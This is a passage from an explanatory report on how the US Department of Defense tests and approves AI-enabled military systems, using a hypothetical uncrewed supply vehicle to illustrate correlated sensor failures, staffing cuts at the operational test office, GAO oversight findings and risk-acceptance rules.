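| Risk acceptance official | Use of the vehicle with its remaining risk | A summary with one risk estimate | The assumptions behind the estimate |

If the safety engineer multiplies the overall miss rates of the detector (8.8%) and the laser sensors (5%), the combined miss rate appears to be 0.44%. But if the lasers miss 40% of the people the detector misses, the actual combined rate is 3.5%, eight times as high. The engineer can't test the lasers on those people, because only the supplier knows in which encounters the detector missed someone.

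The operational test could still reveal the fault. If the 40% applies equally to both postures, the detector and lasers together miss 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% of people lying down. Suppose the test has 60 encounters, two of them with a dummy lying down. The vehicle would detect the dummy both times in about 52% of such tests. If the dummy were lying down in ten of the encounters, the vehicle would detect it every time in only about 4% of tests. The testers can therefore keep the test at 60 encounters, provided they know which ones to stage.

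Testers who join after the contract is signed may learn about the problem too late to change the requirement cheaply. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Department of Defense require developmental and operational testers to contribute to acquisition strategies. This was one of 13 recommendations. The department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

An underestimated risk can also go to the wrong official. Under US acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept low and medium safety risks, but a serious risk goes to a more senior official and a high risk to the service's top acquisition executive. MIL-STD-882E also requires a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If the estimate is too low, the people with the most authority to refuse the vehicle may never review the risk.

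Separate reviews can also miss a fault that spans their areas. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, describes a robot that passes two reviews. The cyber team looks for familiar software vulnerabilities, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers that a printed pattern could lead the robot's vision system to trigger a dangerous manoeuvre.

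Kapusta and colleagues propose that all reviewers contribute evidence to a single claim that the system will achieve its purpose within a defined scope without unacceptable risk. The programme would also need a plan for keeping that claim valid in service. On the supply vehicle, the shared claim would give someone a reason to ask whether the detector and lasers miss the same people. But developers choose the risk assessment methods under this framework, so it can't ensure that anyone will ask that question.

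### Information that suppliers hold

To follow the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems, a programme needs information that may be available only from the developer, such as where the training data came from and which version of the model produced each result. The manual is addressed to the department, so a supplier has to provide this information only if its contract requires it. If the contract doesn't, the programme has to negotiate for the information later, when changing suppliers may be too expensive.

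CNAS recommends that contracts require suppliers to share their design techniques and engineering practices, and to identify which parts of a system use AI. Otherwise testers may face "hidden AI". On the supply vehicle, for example, they might assume the tracker is a hand-written program when the supplier has replaced it with a neural network. Browne and Bailey also want contracts to settle data rights, so that the armed forces aren't left with a model they can't inspect or update.

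Limited evidence suggests that programmes don't always get the information they need. In a GAO survey, the Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The problem also occurs outside AI. Air Force officials had difficulty getting timely data on the T-7A, a training aircraft (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). These individual examples can't show how common the problem is.

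Suppliers have good reasons to protect their training data and weights, which are valuable to competitors, and an enemy who steals a model can use it to prepare attacks. But testers don't always need the most sensitive material. Recall figures for each posture would have shown the detector's weakness without revealing any images. For closer examination, testers could run the model on a secure computer that the supplier controls, although they would then have to trust the supplier not to replace the model or learn from the test images.

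### What GAO found in October 2026

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides the policy and guidance for "Responsible AI", the Department of Defense's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI. The armed services and defence agencies carry it out. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, though they thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Without a complete list, the department can't check that someone has tested every system.

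GAO also asked ten services, agencies and commands about one AI use each. EconoTimes reports these answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs in service? | Seven yes, three didn't know |
| Does guidance provide for an oversight body? | Nine had set one up or begun to |

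Oversight bodies were therefore more common than identified risks. Creating a committee is easier than finding out how a system fails, and easier to report as progress. Ten cases can't represent all 378, and the survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show the effects of the January 2026 strategy.

As of February 2026, the CDAO office responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. In August 2025, the department had moved CDAO down a level, so that it reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

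The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that during the gap, Air Force officials had trouble getting information about other organisations' practices while they set up their own oversight. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both.

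Empty posts in a policy office leave fewer people to notice when two services have the same problem, or to turn a principle such as reliability into something a tester can measure. Other organisations run the tests, so the empty posts don't prove that any particular system is unsafe.

### Cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a reduction from 126 civilian posts (106 of them filled) to 30.

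The office has since regained some posts. The units listed by GAO had 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The same list adds up to 89 posts for May 2025, not 126, so comparing 45 with 126 may overstate the remaining loss. The section for land and expeditionary warfare, which would probably oversee a supply vehicle, went from 19 posts to four, and then to five.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. Some programmes were removed because they had ended or merged, rather than because of a lack of staff.

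The remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They warned that weapons may reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their own office was cut, which may colour their judgement, but they also know which checks they no longer make. Outsiders can't easily test the warning because undocumented shortfalls won't appear in any count.

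Programmes that use the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for fielding equipment quickly without some of the usual steps, receive even less attention. In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110, as Scanlon reported. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee these programmes.

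The public can also now see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The members asked him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Congress has required the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In June 2026, DOT&E was still analysing how many people it needs.

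### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. It sets new deadlines for AI development and directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission. It also calls for models without developer usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and makes "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying models. Removing a developer's restrictions gives commanders more choice about how to use a model, but it doesn't show that the model works.

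The strategy affects testing most directly through its Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. The board can't cancel the initial operational test of a major programme, because a statute requires it. But the rules on independent test data in the manual on testing AI-enabled systems are department policy, so the board could in principle waive them. That power is not evidence that the board has done so or that any harm has resulted.

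Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of old barriers long overdue, but they complain that the department has not built up the policy, staff and infrastructure for evaluation at the same pace. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. It also requires new models to be in use within a month.

### British, Australian and NATO practice

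Britain's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI systems from planning to use. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers to ensure that they use AI responsibly. As in the US manual, each project must set its own numerical pass marks.

The larger difference is in the British safety rules that apply alongside it. These require an assurance case about safety, called a safety case. Commanders known as duty holders are personally accountable for risks to life from the activities they control. They must reduce each risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

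Under this rule, the supply vehicle would have to do more than meet the contract. If retraining on images of people lying down were cheap and effective, a duty holder who knew about the weakness would have to insist on it. MIL-STD-882E also calls for risk reduction, but within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so it differs from this rule partly in emphasis. A duty holder who receives only the figure of 91.2% knows no more about the weakness than the American official does.

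*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report from Australia's defence research organisation, suggests that contractors on higher-risk projects deliver a legal and ethical assurance plan. The method is advice rather than binding policy. In 2021 NATO agreed principles for the responsible use of AI, and in 2023 a NATO board began work on a certification standard. However, member states still test and approve their own weapons.

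### Adapting the existing test bodies

In 2023, the National Academies committee on Air Force testing concluded that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as they do to aircraft. The Air Force already has test ranges, trained testers and 75 years of experience, and it is especially good at assessing how pilots work with machines. On this view, building a separate testing system would be wasteful when the existing one mainly lacks data, AI skills and ways to test continuously.

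The X-62A flights support this position, since an established test school took learned programs from simulation to live dogfights in stages. But the committee found that the Air Force tested AI with ad hoc methods and had no cadre of AI experts. The officer appointed in 2022 to lead AI testing lacked the authority to change this, so the committee recommended appointing a general or senior civilian with more power. The test bodies may well be able to adapt, but they need staff to do so, and cuts such as those at DOT&E make it harder.

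### The cost of delay

People who want faster fielding can point out that delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose ambushes kill two soldiers a month in crewed supply trucks that the uncrewed vehicle would replace. Twelve soldiers would then die during six more months of testing. Suppose also that a hidden fault in the vehicle would kill three people a month over two years, 72 in all, and that the extra testing would certainly reveal it in time for a repair. The testing saves lives on balance only if the chance of such a fault is greater than 12 ÷ 72, or one in six.

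The calculation gives the same weight to soldiers and villagers, and it includes only two options for the army, full use or none. Using a few vehicles on routes without civilians could save some drivers while the tests continue. But the example shows that more testing isn't always the cautious choice, particularly when earlier evidence makes a serious fault unlikely.

Kapusta and colleagues say that uncertainty about development, testing and approval has slowed the adoption of many useful AI systems. They expect clear criteria to speed up fielding, since developers would know from the start what evidence they need. CNAS would revise test safety rules that assume a crew on board, because a test crash endangers fewer people when the vehicle is uncrewed. Both changes would save time without discarding evidence. An argument for skipping tests would need an estimate of how many people have died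 because of delays, and neither source gives one.

### Who sets the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West object that the AI industry is using talk of an arms race to justify lower safety thresholds. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr also worked during an arms race, but he held that technologists in a democracy should only estimate risks, and that society should decide how much to accept.

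For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. If 100,000 people live along the supply routes, the same limit would allow ten deaths a year. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a year could then fail in at most one encounter in 10,000, if every failure is fatal. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is this low would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The limit for a war zone might reasonably be different, but if officials set it before the tests, nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit a detector's poor results.

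The waiver board and the smaller test office are evidence of weaker checks, while Khlaaf and Myers West allege something slightly different, a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold means that officials knowingly accept more deaths, whereas weaker checks can let the vehicle exceed an unchanged official limit without anyone finding out. MIL-STD-882E also let officials accept high risks long before the current push for AI, so some of the discretion that worries Khlaaf and Myers West is not new. Their argument would be easier to judge if the Pentagon published the failure rates it has accepted for AI-enabled systems and the number of trials behind each one.
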